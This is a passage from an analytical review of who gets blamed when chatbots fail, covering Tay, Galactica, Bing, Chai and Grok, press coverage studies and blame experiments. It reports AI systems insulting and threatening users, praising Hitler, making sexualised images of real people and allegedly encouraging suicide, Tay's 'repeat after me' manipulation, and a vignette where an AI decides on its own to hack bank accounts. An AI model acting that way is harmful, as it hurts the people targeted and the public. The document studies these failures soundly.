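Durusau (2016), in *"Not Understanding" was Tay's Vulnerability?*, asked that same evening what the vulnerability was. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Tay* names two weaknesses that Lee left out, the repeat function and the poor filtering of users' tweets. Lee also did not make clear whether Tay had learned its slogans or only repeated them. His phrase "exploited a vulnerability" suggests a trick, while his later remark that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people" suggests learning.

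Lee said equally little about the choice of platform. He called Twitter "the logical place" to reach a massive group of users and did not mention its reputation for harassment, which was already well known. The Guardian's report on Coca-Cola also quotes a leaked memo that Twitter's chief executive, Dick Costolo, had sent to his staff in early 2015, in which he wrote, "We suck at dealing with abuse and trolls on the platform". Costolo took "full responsibility" as well, but he added, "It's nobody else's fault but mine". Companies can evidently be blunter in private than in their public statements.

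Lee had blamed both users and Microsoft, so reporters could emphasise either. The BBC's *Tay* opened with the observation that "people on the internet can be cruel", while TechRadar's *Microsoft apologizes for 'critical oversight' following Tay's meltdown* put Microsoft's mistake in the headline. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reported Quinn's criticism of the design process, which Lee had not discussed.

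At the end of the post, Lee wrote that Microsoft could not predict every misuse "without learning from mistakes", and that doing AI properly meant trying it on many people, "often in public forums". This argument has some merit, since laboratory tests can't fully reproduce the behaviour of 4chan users. But it also meant that members of the public would be insulted while Microsoft learned. Scatter Lab's chief executive made a similar argument about Lee Luda in 2021, when he cited Tay and, as The Asia Business Daily reported, called bad language an "opportunity" for the system to learn which words were bad.

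### Misuse and long conversations

Galactica, which Meta released in November 2022, was a language model for scientists rather than a chatbot with a personality. Meta trained it on some 48 million scientific papers and other documents and offered it as a tool for summarising research and writing articles. It made up references and wrote fluent nonsense, including a widely shared history of bears in space. Meta took the public demo down after three days. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, wrote on Twitter that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it", and added, "Happy?"

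Some people had been using Galactica for fun, but others were researchers who asked it about their own subjects, as Meta had invited them to do, and found that the answers were wrong. Michael Black, a computer scientist who tried this, called the results dangerous because they sounded authoritative. It is hard to call asking a scientific model scientific questions misuse. Meta had warned that the model could invent things, which helps its case somewhat. LeCun was speaking for himself, while the Galactica team said only that it had paused the demonstration after feedback.

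Microsoft was more careful three months later, when the chatbot in its Bing search engine began threatening people. In a blog post on 15 February 2023, the company wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be "prompted/provoked" into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft said the chatbot also tended to reflect the tone of the questions, but that this took "a lot of prompting" and most people would never see it. The next day, The New York Times published Kevin Roose's two-hour conversation with the chatbot, which told him it loved him. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that the more a user tries to "tease it down a hallucinatory path", the further the chatbot gets from reality.

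On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, counting one question and one answer as a turn. It relaxed the limits slightly a few days later.

The explanation is plausible, since a model bases each reply on the conversation so far and a longer conversation contains more that could cause an error, but it does not cover every failure. One of the best-known exchanges began with a man's question about cinema times for the new *Avatar* film. The chatbot insisted that the year was 2022, and after only a handful of corrections it told him that he had "not been a good user".

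Blaming long sessions also indirectly blames users for something the designer controls. Microsoft could have limited session length before launching Bing's chatbot, and it did set a limit within days of the launch. The company said it "didn't fully envision" people using Bing for entertainment. But in 2018, Zhou and colleagues had reported that conversations with Microsoft's own XiaoIce averaged 23 turns, and they treated that length as a measure of success.

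### Chai and its supplier

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had killed himself after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot called Eliza, on an app made by the start-up Chai Research. The company could have blamed the underlying model, which it had adapted from one that EleutherAI, a group of researchers, had released for anyone to use.

Chai co-founder Thomas Rialan told Vice that it would not be accurate to blame EleutherAI's model, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was the result of Chai's own work. His co-founder, William Beauchamp, said that the company had worked around the clock to add a message offering help when a conversation turned to suicide. Vice's reporters tried the app afterwards and could still get it to discuss methods of suicide.

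Rialan's remark is one of the clearest admissions of a design cause that any chatbot company has made, and he could easily have avoided making it. He said that the company's own tuning had made the chatbot emotional and engaging, but he did not say that the tuning had caused the death. He was also describing, with some pride, what the company sold.

### Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave the widest range of explanations for a single failure. In May 2025, when its chatbot Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of its instructions. That located the fault inside the company while separating it from the company's wishes.

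On 8 July Grok praised Hitler on X (formerly Twitter) and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". This partly admitted a design fault, but it also blamed users for manipulating Grok. In one exchange, however, a user had asked which twentieth-century figure would best deal with an offensive post, and Grok had named Hitler without the user suggesting him.

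On 12 July xAI apologised and gave a different cause. It said a change to the code around the model had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok susceptible to the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. xAI published the instructions it held responsible, which told Grok to match the tone of a post, keep its reply engaging and not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". xAI said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". But Musk also complained that month of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", and promised to be more selective about training data.

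Within days, companies had blamed users, code and data. All three may have contributed. xAI's explanation is the most credible because the company published the wording of its instructions, even though it was embarrassing. The wording resembles what the railway manager wanted from a cheeky chatbot. But xAI did not identify who wrote or approved the instructions, and its term for part of what went wrong, "deprecated code", makes them sound like something left over from earlier developers.

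The next scandal began at the end of December 2025. Users of X were asking Grok to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. This time Musk and X blamed only the users. On 3 January 2026 Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". He later added that Grok did not generate images spontaneously, only at users' request.

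The users in this case were as much to blame as any chatbot users have been. They wanted the harm, asked for it in plain words, and targeted real people. But Musk's comparison with uploading leaves out that xAI's system made the pictures and X published them, whereas a person who uploads a picture already has it. X soon restricted image generation to paying subscribers, and the following week it announced that it had blocked Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes, so it could have blocked these requests earlier.

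A user asked Grok to apologise, and it wrote a remorseful first-person post about a sexualised image of two young girls. Several news organisations reported that Grok had apologised. Journalists who asked xAI for comment got an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies".

### What a company gains by naming somebody else

What the companies did about these failures is more uniform than what they said.

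| Case | Whom the company or its executives named | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|
| SimSimi, 2012 and 2017 | Users who had taught it | Erased Thai swear words; suspended the service in Ireland |
| Coca-Cola, 2015 | Gawker | Switched off its tweet generator |
| Tay, 2016 | Attackers; Microsoft, for not foreseeing them | Took Tay offline |
| Galactica, 2022 | People misusing it | Withdrew the demonstration |
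| Bing, 2023 | Long sessions and provocation | Limited the length of conversations |
| Chai, 2023 | Its own tuning | Added an offer of help when users mentioned suicide |
| Grok, July 2025 | Users, then code, then training data | Removed the instructions |
| Grok, January 2026 | Users | Restricted image generation, then blocked some edits |

Even the companies that blamed users changed their products. This shows that they had control over the products, but not that they were at fault for the failures. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of negligence, partly to avoid discouraging people from making repairs.

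Prahl and Goh (2021) collected 23 cases in which AI had failed, along with what the company said and how the media covered it. Several of the standard responses from research on corporate crises also worked for AI, while others tended not to. They also found a newer strategy, in which a company takes advantage of uncertainty about who is accountable for an AI system. The study can show that companies use this strategy, but it is weak evidence of how well the strategy works, because the sample is small and success was measured by press coverage.

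*Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures* (Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues, 2025) explains that Prahl and Goh use the term "mirroring" for when a company denies responsibility and blames the public's misuse of the technology. Coca-Cola's statement and LeCun's tweet are both close to pure examples. Lee's post is a mixture, because he blamed the attackers and then apologised.

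Jimenez Barreto and colleagues tested the strategy on 586 Americans, who read a news story about an invented airline's chatbot. Depending on the version, the blame fell on the airline, the chatbot, its developer or the customers. The airline then blamed its customers, in some versions while expressing sympathy for them. Without sympathy, the airline's reputation averaged 3.96 out of 7 when the news story had also blamed customers and 3.46 when it had blamed someone else. With sympathy, it averaged about 4.3 in both cases.

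The airline did not apologise or accept blame in any version, so the experiment compares two ways of denying responsibility and cannot show that denial works better than an apology. Choi (2024) compared apologies with denials and excuses in *The Role of Ethics of Care Messaging in AI Crisis Communication*, using an invented company and 532 participants. Apologies did more for the company's reputation and its relationship with the public, although many of the direct effects were not statistically significant. On this evidence, Microsoft's more honest Friday post was better public relations than its Thursday statement.

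The American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021) summarises research in which consumers punished a brand less for an algorithm's error than for a person's. This would give a company a reason to talk as if a chatbot had acted alone. Air Canada came close to arguing this before a tribunal. When a family sued OpenAI, the company instead cited the user's misuse.

A company that sells AI has an incentive to blame people for its failures. In August 2023 a Microsoft website published a travel guide to Ottawa that recommended the city's food bank as an attraction and suggested going "on an empty stomach". Microsoft said that "the issue was due to human error" and that the article had come from a combination of algorithms and human review, not a large language model. Truthout's *Blaming Workers for AI Shortcomings* called it disingenuous to blame the reviewer for text that a machine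 had almost certainly generated. Microsoft was by then putting language models into most of its products, so blaming the technology would have hurt its business more than blaming an employee.

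## How the press and social media users assigned blame

Most people who heard about Tay read a news story or a joke on Twitter rather than Peter Lee's post, so what they knew of Microsoft's explanation depended largely on which parts journalists repeated. Researchers at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona later tried to measure whom the press had blamed.

### Fifty-six stories about Tay

*Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) draws on 56 news stories from thirteen online outlets. About half the outlets were Spanish, including El País and El Mundo, and the others included The Guardian, The New York Times, Wired and The Verge. Three people read the stories and answered a fixed list of questions about them.

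The coders recorded each story's frame, the angle from which it presents an event and so suggests who or what caused it. The researchers took five frames from a well-known study of European political news: conflict, human interest and emotion, economic consequences, moral judgment, and the attribution of responsibility for a problem to a person, group or institution. The coders also recorded who had caused Tay's failure, how it had happened, what followed and who had suffered.

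To check that the coders applied the frames in the same way, the researchers calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ. Dₒ is the disagreement observed between the coders, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Their score was 0.91, so the coders disagreed about 9% as much as they would have by chance. Researchers usually accept scores above 0.8.

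Half of the stories mainly attributed responsibility, and none used the economic or moral frame. The other answers were as follows.

| Question | Answers, as a share of the 56 stories |
|---|---|
| Who was responsible? | Twitter users, 40%; Microsoft, 17% |
| What caused the failure? | An orchestrated attack by users, about a third; the interaction between people and the software, 18%; the learning code, 14% |
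| Who suffered? | Tay, 33%; the women and the ethnic and religious groups it had insulted, 12%; AI as a technology, 9%; Twitter users or people in general, 9%; Microsoft, 5% |
| What was the main consequence? | Microsoft disconnected Tay and apologised, about a third; Tay became a mirror of the worst of humanity, 25% |

In the typical story, malicious strangers attacked a vulnerable chatbot, and Microsoft appeared only at the end, when it had to switch the chatbot off. About a fifth of the stories repeated remarks that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had made at its annual conference, most often that the company wanted technology to get "the best of humanity and not the worst".

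Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues concluded that the press had adopted Microsoft's version of events, including Lee's claim of a "coordinated attack" in his post, and had served the company's interests by doing so. Their figures support part of this conclusion, but the study has several weaknesses.

The article dates its collection of stories from April to November 2016, but Tay failed on 23 and 24 March, and even its brief return was over by the end of that month. If April is correct, the sample misses the first week of reporting and covers journalists who had already had time to read Lee's post, which would inflate the share of stories about an attack. The date may be a slip, since the article also puts Tay's launch on a Saturday, when it was a Wednesday, and counts three days from 25 to 30 March.

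The choice of outlets also limits what the percentages can show. The study started with the most-read online newspapers in Spain, kept those that had published at least two stories about Tay, and added foreign and technology titles that were prominent there. This is a reasonable way to find out what Spanish readers saw, but it leaves out BuzzFeed News, The Washington Post and Fortune, which did some of the more informative early reporting. The study also does not give separate results for the Spanish outlets, whose reporters were far from both Microsoft and 4chan and may have relied more on the company's statements.

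The score of 0.91 applies to the five frames. The paper gives no separate score for who was responsible, which is harder to code because a reporter can blame two parties in one paragraph. The sample is also small, so the gap between 40% and 17% is about a dozen stories.

The paper argues that everyone who dealt with Tay shares responsibility for what it did but that only Microsoft has to account for it, and it calls the coverage "simplistic, non-critical and misleading". That judgment needs a standard for accurate coverage. Users did dictate many of the most notorious tweets, so a reporter who named them was not necessarily favouring Microsoft. The paper also argues that users should account for their own messages "although not for those of Tay", but when a user typed a slogan after "repeat after me", Tay posted the same message.

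A fairer complaint is that many reporters repeated only half of what Lee had written, since his claim about attackers seems to have been reported more widely than his acceptance of responsibility. Stories that treated Tay as the injured party outnumbered those that gave that role to the people it insulted by nearly three to one, even though its tweets could hurt people but not a chatbot. These figures are stronger grounds for criticizing the press because they do not depend on any theory of what went wrong inside Tay.

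### Headlines and the stories under them

Matt Scherer, who wrote about AI regulation, had noticed the same tendency within days. The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published his *Tay the Racist Chatbot* on 27 March (Scherer, 2016). He listed a number of headlines and found that the media had "overwhelmingly focused" on the people who talked to Tay and had paid much less attention to its designers.

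A larger collection partly supports him. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* lists sixteen news headlines about Tay from 2016. Five of them blame users, including The Washington Post's "Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac" and Wired's "It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk". None blames Microsoft's decisions about Tay's filters or functions. Most of the others describe what Tay had become or how Microsoft reacted, as in CBS News's "Microsoft shuts down AI chatbot after it turned into a Nazi", which doesn't attribute the change to anyone.

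Volunteers submit stories to the database, so the sixteen stories are not a random sample. The Verge and The Telegraph both called Tay "innocent" in their opening sentences, which is consistent with the Spanish study's finding that many journalists wrote about the chatbot as a victim.

Headlines exaggerated how one-sided the reporting was. Scherer conceded that most of the stories on his list stated or implied that Microsoft should have seen the trouble coming. The headline of Ethan Chiel's article for Fusion, for example, blamed the chatbot's racism on users with the words "Surprise, it was 4chan and 8chan". But in a passage that Neff and Nagy quote, Chiel wrote that companies could not "cavalierly" put easily abused bots on a service with a massive harassment problem, and that "this is on Microsoft too". MediaPost's *Tay It Ain't So* also divided the blame. It called Microsoft the "latest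 victim" of malfeasance on social media, right after questioning why companies ever think it wise to let the public loose on their accounts.

Russell Thomas, the doctoral student who had looked for the source of the "repeat after me" function, complained instead that hardly anyone had investigated. In *media coverage of tayfail was all foam* (2016), he estimated that there had been about 500 articles on Tay, at least 25 of which promised to explain what went wrong or what lessons to draw. He found no original research in any major outlet and only three exceptions among blogs and smaller publications. Some reporters quoted AI experts, but the experts had not examined Tay either.

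Thomas suggested several reasons. The tweets seemed to need no explanation, the story fit a familiar one about AI going rogue, and news organisations short of money were copying from each other. His "none" is too harsh, because BuzzFeed News had talked to sources at Microsoft and documented how one user got past Tay's defences. But copying would explain much of the pattern, since Microsoft was the only party with inside knowledge and had supplied a short, quotable explanation that blamed some users.

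Scherer thought it could be reasonable to go easy on designers. Rules of politeness vary between cultures and change over time, so nobody can program them all in advance, and a system that can't learn bad things may also fail to learn good ones. He doubted that a warning label would have put off Tay's trolls. But he also saw practical difficulties in blaming the people a system learns from. It may be impossible to tell where the system picked something up, or it may have learned from thousands of people who each contributed very little. Some of them may not know that it is learning from them. That was almost exactly the position of the women whose private messages went into Lee Luda, which Scatter Lab released nearly five years later.

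### The people who blamed Microsoft at once

Some people blamed Microsoft within a day of Tay's failure, including several who knew from experience how people build or abuse such software. Zoë Quinn, the game developer whom Tay had insulted, blamed both the trolls and the design in one tweet. Quinn posted a screenshot of the insult, wrote that it had taken "them" only hours to ruin the bot, and called this the problem with "content-neutral algorithms", meaning software that treats an insult like any other text. In another tweet, Quinn said that designers who don't ask "how could this be used to hurt someone" have failed.

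Ingram reported more specific advice from Azeem Azhar, an AI expert, who said Microsoft could have listed forbidden terms or narrowed the range of Tay's replies. It could also have had people check the replies for the first few days, even if that slowed Tay down. Such advice is easier to give after a failure, and it does not by itself prove that Microsoft was careless.

Sinders (2016), in *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design*, had a better answer to the charge that critics were relying on hindsight. Sinders, who tested and designed chatbot software for a living, pointed out that Microsoft had prepared careful replies about the death of Eric Garner, but apparently not about rape, domestic violence or Gamergate. Microsoft therefore knew that some subjects needed special treatment and how to provide it. It lacked a good list of those subjects, even though Gamergate had been notorious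 on Twitter for a year and a half.

Sinders was also unusually tolerant of the trolls. She wrote that people like to find out where a machine breaks, much as players run into the walls of a video game to look for glitches. She thought this was human nature and useful to engineers, and that a company that expects only polite conversation has made a "gross oversight". Hers is the most persuasive of the early criticisms, although it is a little generous to the people who used Tay to abuse Quinn, since they weren't looking for glitches.

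Motherboard, Vice's technology site, noticed that "more than a few posts" about Tay had gone out of their way to excuse Microsoft because Tay was only an experimental algorithm. Motherboard itself blamed the programmers' "rosy assumption" about the people Tay would meet, but said it did not want to blame the company for what trolls had done. Reason (2016), a libertarian magazine, doubted that there had been a coordinated effort and quoted a Twitter user who said people don't need coordination to post "lulzy things at a chat bot". In mid-April, the Northern Public Radio commentary *Who's To Blame For Errant Algorithm?* (2016) accused Microsoft of first trying to "blame the victim", although the users in question had been typing Nazi slogans.

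The AI specialist Alex Champandard tweeted that blaming bot authors would halt progress in creative AI, and added, "You don't blame Photoshop for what users make!" Bryson (2016), another AI specialist, replied in *Bot authoring is not tool building* that he had confused a tool with something made using one. If Microsoft had sold a kit for building chatbots and 4% of customers had built abusive ones, she wrote, it would make sense to condemn those customers, though one might still want to regulate the kit. But Tay was a single bot that Microsoft had built itself and encouraged many people to talk to.

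Champandard's comparison with Photoshop works best for the dictated tweets, where a user supplied every word and the software added nothing. Even for those tweets, the comparison is incomplete because Tay posted its users' slogans from an account that Microsoft owned and advertised, while Photoshop does not publish its users' pictures under Adobe's name. The comparison does not work at all for the replies that nobody dictated.

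Bryson thought Microsoft should have known better, but she praised it for taking responsibility, which Lee had done in the half of his post that many reporters left out. Another maker of Twitter bots, by contrast, had recently told a conference that anyone who held him responsible for his bots did not understand agency.

### A thousand tweets

Like journalists, Twitter users had to decide what Tay's story was about. Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016 with one of three hashtags. They chose tweets that commented on Tay's actions or character, read them for recurring themes, sorted them by wording and tone, and compared impressions to find what either had missed. This method can show how people talked about Tay but not how many held each view, and Neff and Nagy give no counts.

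Researchers found two broad themes in responses to Tay. In the first, people saw Tay as a victim. They wrote that the chatbot had held up a mirror to society, that prejudice is learned, or that a child raised by the village of Twitter was bound to turn out badly. One asked why Microsoft should apologise at all. Some blamed millennials, although Microsoft had designed Tay to imitate one. Others compared Tay to Donald Trump, who was then running for president.

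In the second theme, people saw Tay as a threat. They cited the *Terminator* films or Ultron, the murderous robot in the *Avengers* films, and treated Tay as an early sign that machines would escape human control. Some suspected that it was studying human weaknesses to exploit them.

Tay is helpless in one theme and dangerously powerful in the other, but the designer has only a small role in both. People who saw Tay as a victim assumed that technology is neutral until somebody corrupts it, so they blamed whoever had corrupted it. People who saw Tay as a threat thought the technology was already acting by itself and that human decisions could make little difference. Both accounts leave out the stage when Microsoft chose Twitter, kept the repeat function and decided what to filter.

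Some of the frightened tweets do mention Microsoft. One user announced that it had "created the new Ultron", and another imagined an executive at the company from the *Terminator* films proposing to connect its killer computer network to the internet and asking what could possibly go wrong. These jokes portray reckless designers as mad inventors who unleash a monster, so readers can't learn much from them about a product team with an inadequate list of blocked words.

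Neff and Nagy's selection of tweets may also have made the designer look less important than it was. They wanted comments on Tay's personality and actions, so a tweet that discussed only Microsoft's testing would not have qualified. Searching by hashtag would also have missed tweets without one. As Ingram printed them, Quinn's two tweets had no hashtag, and neither did one in which Jeremy Merrill asked whether Microsoft had thought about the problem at all. Neff and Nagy discuss Quinn's criticism elsewhere in their article, but their thousand tweets are better evidence of how people imagined Tay than of how many blamed its maker.

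Three years later, New America similarly described the public reaction as a split between those who saw a mirror and those who saw a dystopia, but it drew partly on Neff and Nagy and so is not independent confirmation. It also noted that headlines calling Tay a neo-Nazi suggest that it had a coherent ideology, when it had only associations between words. A reader who takes the label literally will want to know who converted Tay, which puts the blame back on the trolls.

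### Coverage of deaths linked to chatbots

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, analysed 5,846 English-language articles from the twelve months around OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after the release, and the articles linked AI more closely with danger and risk. The idea of AI as a threat, once a subject of jokes on Twitter, had become ordinary news. The researchers studied coverage of AI in general, so their results do not show whom reporters blamed when a chatbot failed.

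For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), the psychiatric researchers Chung, Bernier and Hudon searched Google News for reports of specific people who had suffered a psychiatric crisis, or died, after using a chatbot. They found 71 articles in English and French about 36 cases. Two coders read every article and settled their disagreements by discussion. The researchers studied the reporting and did not try to establish whether chatbots had caused the harm.

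The main cause given could be coded in 61 of the 71 articles. It was the behaviour of the AI system in 45, the company or its design choices in 8, and a failure of regulation or of the platform in 2. The other 6 were mixed or unclear. The user does not appear among these causes. Only 4 of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation, such as an earlier illness or trouble elsewhere in the user's life, and 12 explicitly reported a history of mental illness.

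The 8 articles out of 61 (13%) can't be compared directly with the 17% of Tay stories that named Microsoft, because the two studies classify blame differently. Chung and colleagues would presumably count a story saying that ChatGPT encouraged a boy's despair as one about the behaviour of an AI system, even if the boy's parents were suing OpenAI over it. Of the 45 articles for which they recorded information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Calls for regulation appeared in 51 of 60. Many of these stories presented the chatbot as the cause and the company as accountable for it, so the designer was more prominent than the 13% suggests.

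The lawsuits probably also shaped the coverage because, as Chung and colleagues point out, a legal complaint gives journalists a ready-made narrative, identifiable parties and documents to quote. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of 61 articles, and police or medical records in only one. The most detailed account available on deadline had come from the company in Tay's case, but by 2025 it often came from a family's lawyers. Reporters in both periods seem to have relied heavily on whoever had written the story down first, although they were more careful in the later period, when they most often described the causal link as "alleged".

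The researchers searched for articles from November 2022 onwards, but all those they kept date from September 2025 to January 2026, perhaps because they screened only the first hundred results of each search. They therefore missed the first reports of the Belgian man's death in 2023, the Character.AI lawsuit in 2024 and the lawsuit against OpenAI in August 2025. Neither their study nor the one on Tay covers Lee Luda or Bing's chatbot.

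Some headlines can illustrate the years in between, but they are too few and too deliberately chosen to establish a trend. Those from 2016 come from the Incident Database's collection. Wikipedia cites those from 2023 and 2024. The last is from the Associated Press story *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025).

| Date | Outlet | Headline | Who or what is held responsible |
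|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | The Washington Post | "Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac" | Users |
| March 2016 | Wired | "It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk" | Users, including the reader |
| March 2023 | Vice | "Man Dies by Suicide After Talking With AI Chatbot, Widow Says" | The chatbot, by implication |
| October 2024 | NBC News | "Lawsuit claims Character.AI is responsible for teen's suicide" | The company, according to the lawsuit |
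| October 2024 | The New York Times | "Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?" | AI, as a question |
| August 2025 | Associated Press | "Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old" | The chatbot, with the company and its chief executive as defendants |

Users appear as culprits in the 2016 headlines but not in the later ones, which covered failures that did not involve trolls. Few editors would blame a dead teenager in a headline for what a chatbot had told him, whatever they thought about the duties of software companies. Researchers could test whether journalists had changed their minds about designers by coding the coverage of a later failure that resembled Tay's, such as Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025, with the same questions that the Barcelona researchers used.

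## Experiments and surveys on whom people blame

The studies of press coverage counted whom journalists blamed but could not show whom readers blamed. Psychologists have asked people directly, usually with vignettes, which are short stories that end in some harm. Different participants read different versions of a story and rate the parties in it. If the researchers change only one detail between versions and assign the versions at random, a difference in the ratings probably comes from that detail.

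Most of these vignettes feature a robot, a hospital or a bank, and few are about chatbots that insult people. The designer usually appears as "the developer". The results seem to conflict, because people mainly blame the AI in some experiments, the developer in others, and someone called "the user" in others.

### Henry Brown and the bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran the experiments closest to the dispute over users and designers, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. They told 50 British and American participants about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its customers lose millions. Participants then rated Brown and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how much each had caused the loss, deserved blame for it and could have foreseen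 it.

The AI scored much higher than Brown on all three measures. It averaged 80.4 for causal role and 78.4 for blame, compared with 42.2 and 45 for Brown. The AI came last in the causal chain, but few participants seem to have considered this. When they explained their ratings, they more often mentioned intentions and foresight (26% of responses), the AI's autonomy (20%) or rule-breaking (18%).

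In another experiment, with about 160 people, Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI decided for itself. When Brown asked only for money, participants again rated the AI's causal role higher than his, at 79.5 to 50.9. When he told it to get the money by infiltrating accounts at the bank, his rating rose to 82.0 and the AI's fell to 62.2, although the AI still did the hacking.

Tay's users included people in both positions. Someone who typed a slogan after "repeat after me" was giving an order, like Brown in the second version. Someone else asked a harmless question about Ricky Gervais's religion and got a reply that mentioned Hitler. If people judge chatbots as they judged this AI, they would blame the troll for the slogan and Tay for the remark about Gervais. That reading of the technical record is sensible but leaves out Microsoft, just as these two experiments left out the developer.

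Carro and Lagnado also tried a version in which Brown asked for nothing and only told the AI about his political ambitions. The AI then concluded that money would increase its own influence. Participants rated Brown's blame at 49.4, almost the same as when he requested money (49.7), though it is hard to see what he had done wrong. Some participants may have used the middle of the scale to mean "don't know", or assumed that anyone named in such a story must have had a part in it, so a score near 50 does not mean that people thought him half guilty.

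### Stricter standards for people

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. This let them compare how people judge a human and an AI for the same conduct. The table gives the average blame ratings.

| What the party did | If it was Brown | If it was the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the crime | 86.8 | 57.3 |
| Committed the crime on the other's orders | 87.1 | 47.5 |
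| Asked only for money | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Chose the crime and committed it | 93.9 | 73.8 |

Brown got more blame than the AI in every row. The gap was widest for following orders, probably because people think a man, unlike a program, can refuse. So participants judged the AI more leniently than they would have judged a person, even though it got most of the blame in the original story.

Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, found the same leniency with more realistic material. They took people's reports of encounters with AIs that did something wrong and wrote nearly identical versions with a human culprit. In two studies, participants judged the humans' conduct more wrong, more intentional and more blameworthy. Showing participants both versions made no significant difference, so they were apparently not applying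 a double standard by accident. They often explained that the AIs were programmed and so did not mean to do what they did.

A person who supervises an AI also gets some of this leniency. Shank, DeSanti and Maninger (2019), in *When Are Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Agents Faulted for Wrongdoing?*, rewrote four real incidents so that a human decided alone, decided on an AI's recommendation, or monitored an AI that decided. Participants faulted the monitors least, which helps a company that wants to describe its staff as only monitoring an automatic system.

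People who think an AI merely does what it was programmed to do may place more of the blame on its developer. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) gave 1,153 US residents stories about an AI that rejected a job applicant or misjudged a hospital patient, and asked them to rate each party's blame from 0 to 6 and explain why. Participants who mentioned the AI's programming rated the AI's blame about one point lower than others did, and its developer's about half a point higher.

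### What happens when the developer is in the story

Carro and Lagnado added a developer in their fourth experiment, with 159 participants. In the version where Brown orders the crime, the developer released the AI to beat its competitors, even though its own tests had shown that the AI could find ways to attack banks. In the version where Brown asks only for money, the developer had failed to test the AI properly. The table compares the causal ratings with those from the earlier experiment.

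| Party | Brown orders the crime, no developer | Brown orders the crime, with developer | Brown asks for money, no developer | Brown asks for money, with developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 82.0 | 85.7 | 50.9 | 38.1 |
| The AI | 62.2 | 54.3 | 79.5 | 73.3 |
| The developer | – | 77.9 | – | 81.8 |

Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions. When Brown had asked only for money, the developer's blame score was 82.2, compared with 68.5 for the AI and 36.4 for Brown. When Brown had ordered the crime, he scored 87.5 and the developer 77.8. These two scores add up to far more than 100, so participants evidently felt free to hold both seriously to blame. They also thought the developer was better able than Brown to foresee the crime, even when Brown had ordered it.

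Carro and Lagnado treat these results as evidence against the idea of a "responsibility gap", in which a learning machine does harm and no human seems to qualify for blame. The results show that people will find a human to blame, but not that the blame is justified.

Carro and Lagnado also conclude that adding the developer reduced people's ratings of the user but not of the AI, which suggests that the public judges users less harshly once it hears about a careless designer. The evidence for this conclusion is fairly weak. Causal and blame ratings for Brown, the user, fell only in the version where he had asked for something harmless, not in the one where he had ordered the crime. Even in the harmless version, the AI's causal rating also fell, by about 6 points compared with 13 for Brown, and the difference between the two falls was not statistically significant.

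The comparison is also imperfect because the participants came from two different experiments, and those who read about the developer were nearly nine years older on average. The harmless version had also changed. Brown now went grocery shopping and left the AI running, although the developer expected users to supervise it. This should have raised Brown's ratings, so the effect of including the developer may have been larger than it looks.

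A fifth experiment suggests another explanation for the fall. Carro and Lagnado removed the developer again and described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Although this only described the same AI in more detail, Brown's causal rating when he had asked only for money dropped to 25.0, half of what it had been and lower than it was with the developer present. People may rate a minor participant as less of a cause when the list of participants gets longer, whoever is on it.

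Participants also answered a version of the "but for" question by estimating how likely the loss would have been without Brown. When he had ordered the crime, their estimate was about 24 out of 100 if the story had no developer and 58.8 if it had one. With a developer in the story, they thought the crime could well have happened without Brown but blamed him just as much, so they were not assigning blame by the "but for" test alone.

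People may blame developers even when a story gives them no particular reason to. In the first experiment in *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Fosso Wamba, 2022), 276 Americans read that a factory robot called George had crushed the head of Lucy, a woman who worked beside him. Some read that he did it on purpose because he had learned that he worked faster without her, and others that he had malfunctioned or was somewhere he should not have been.

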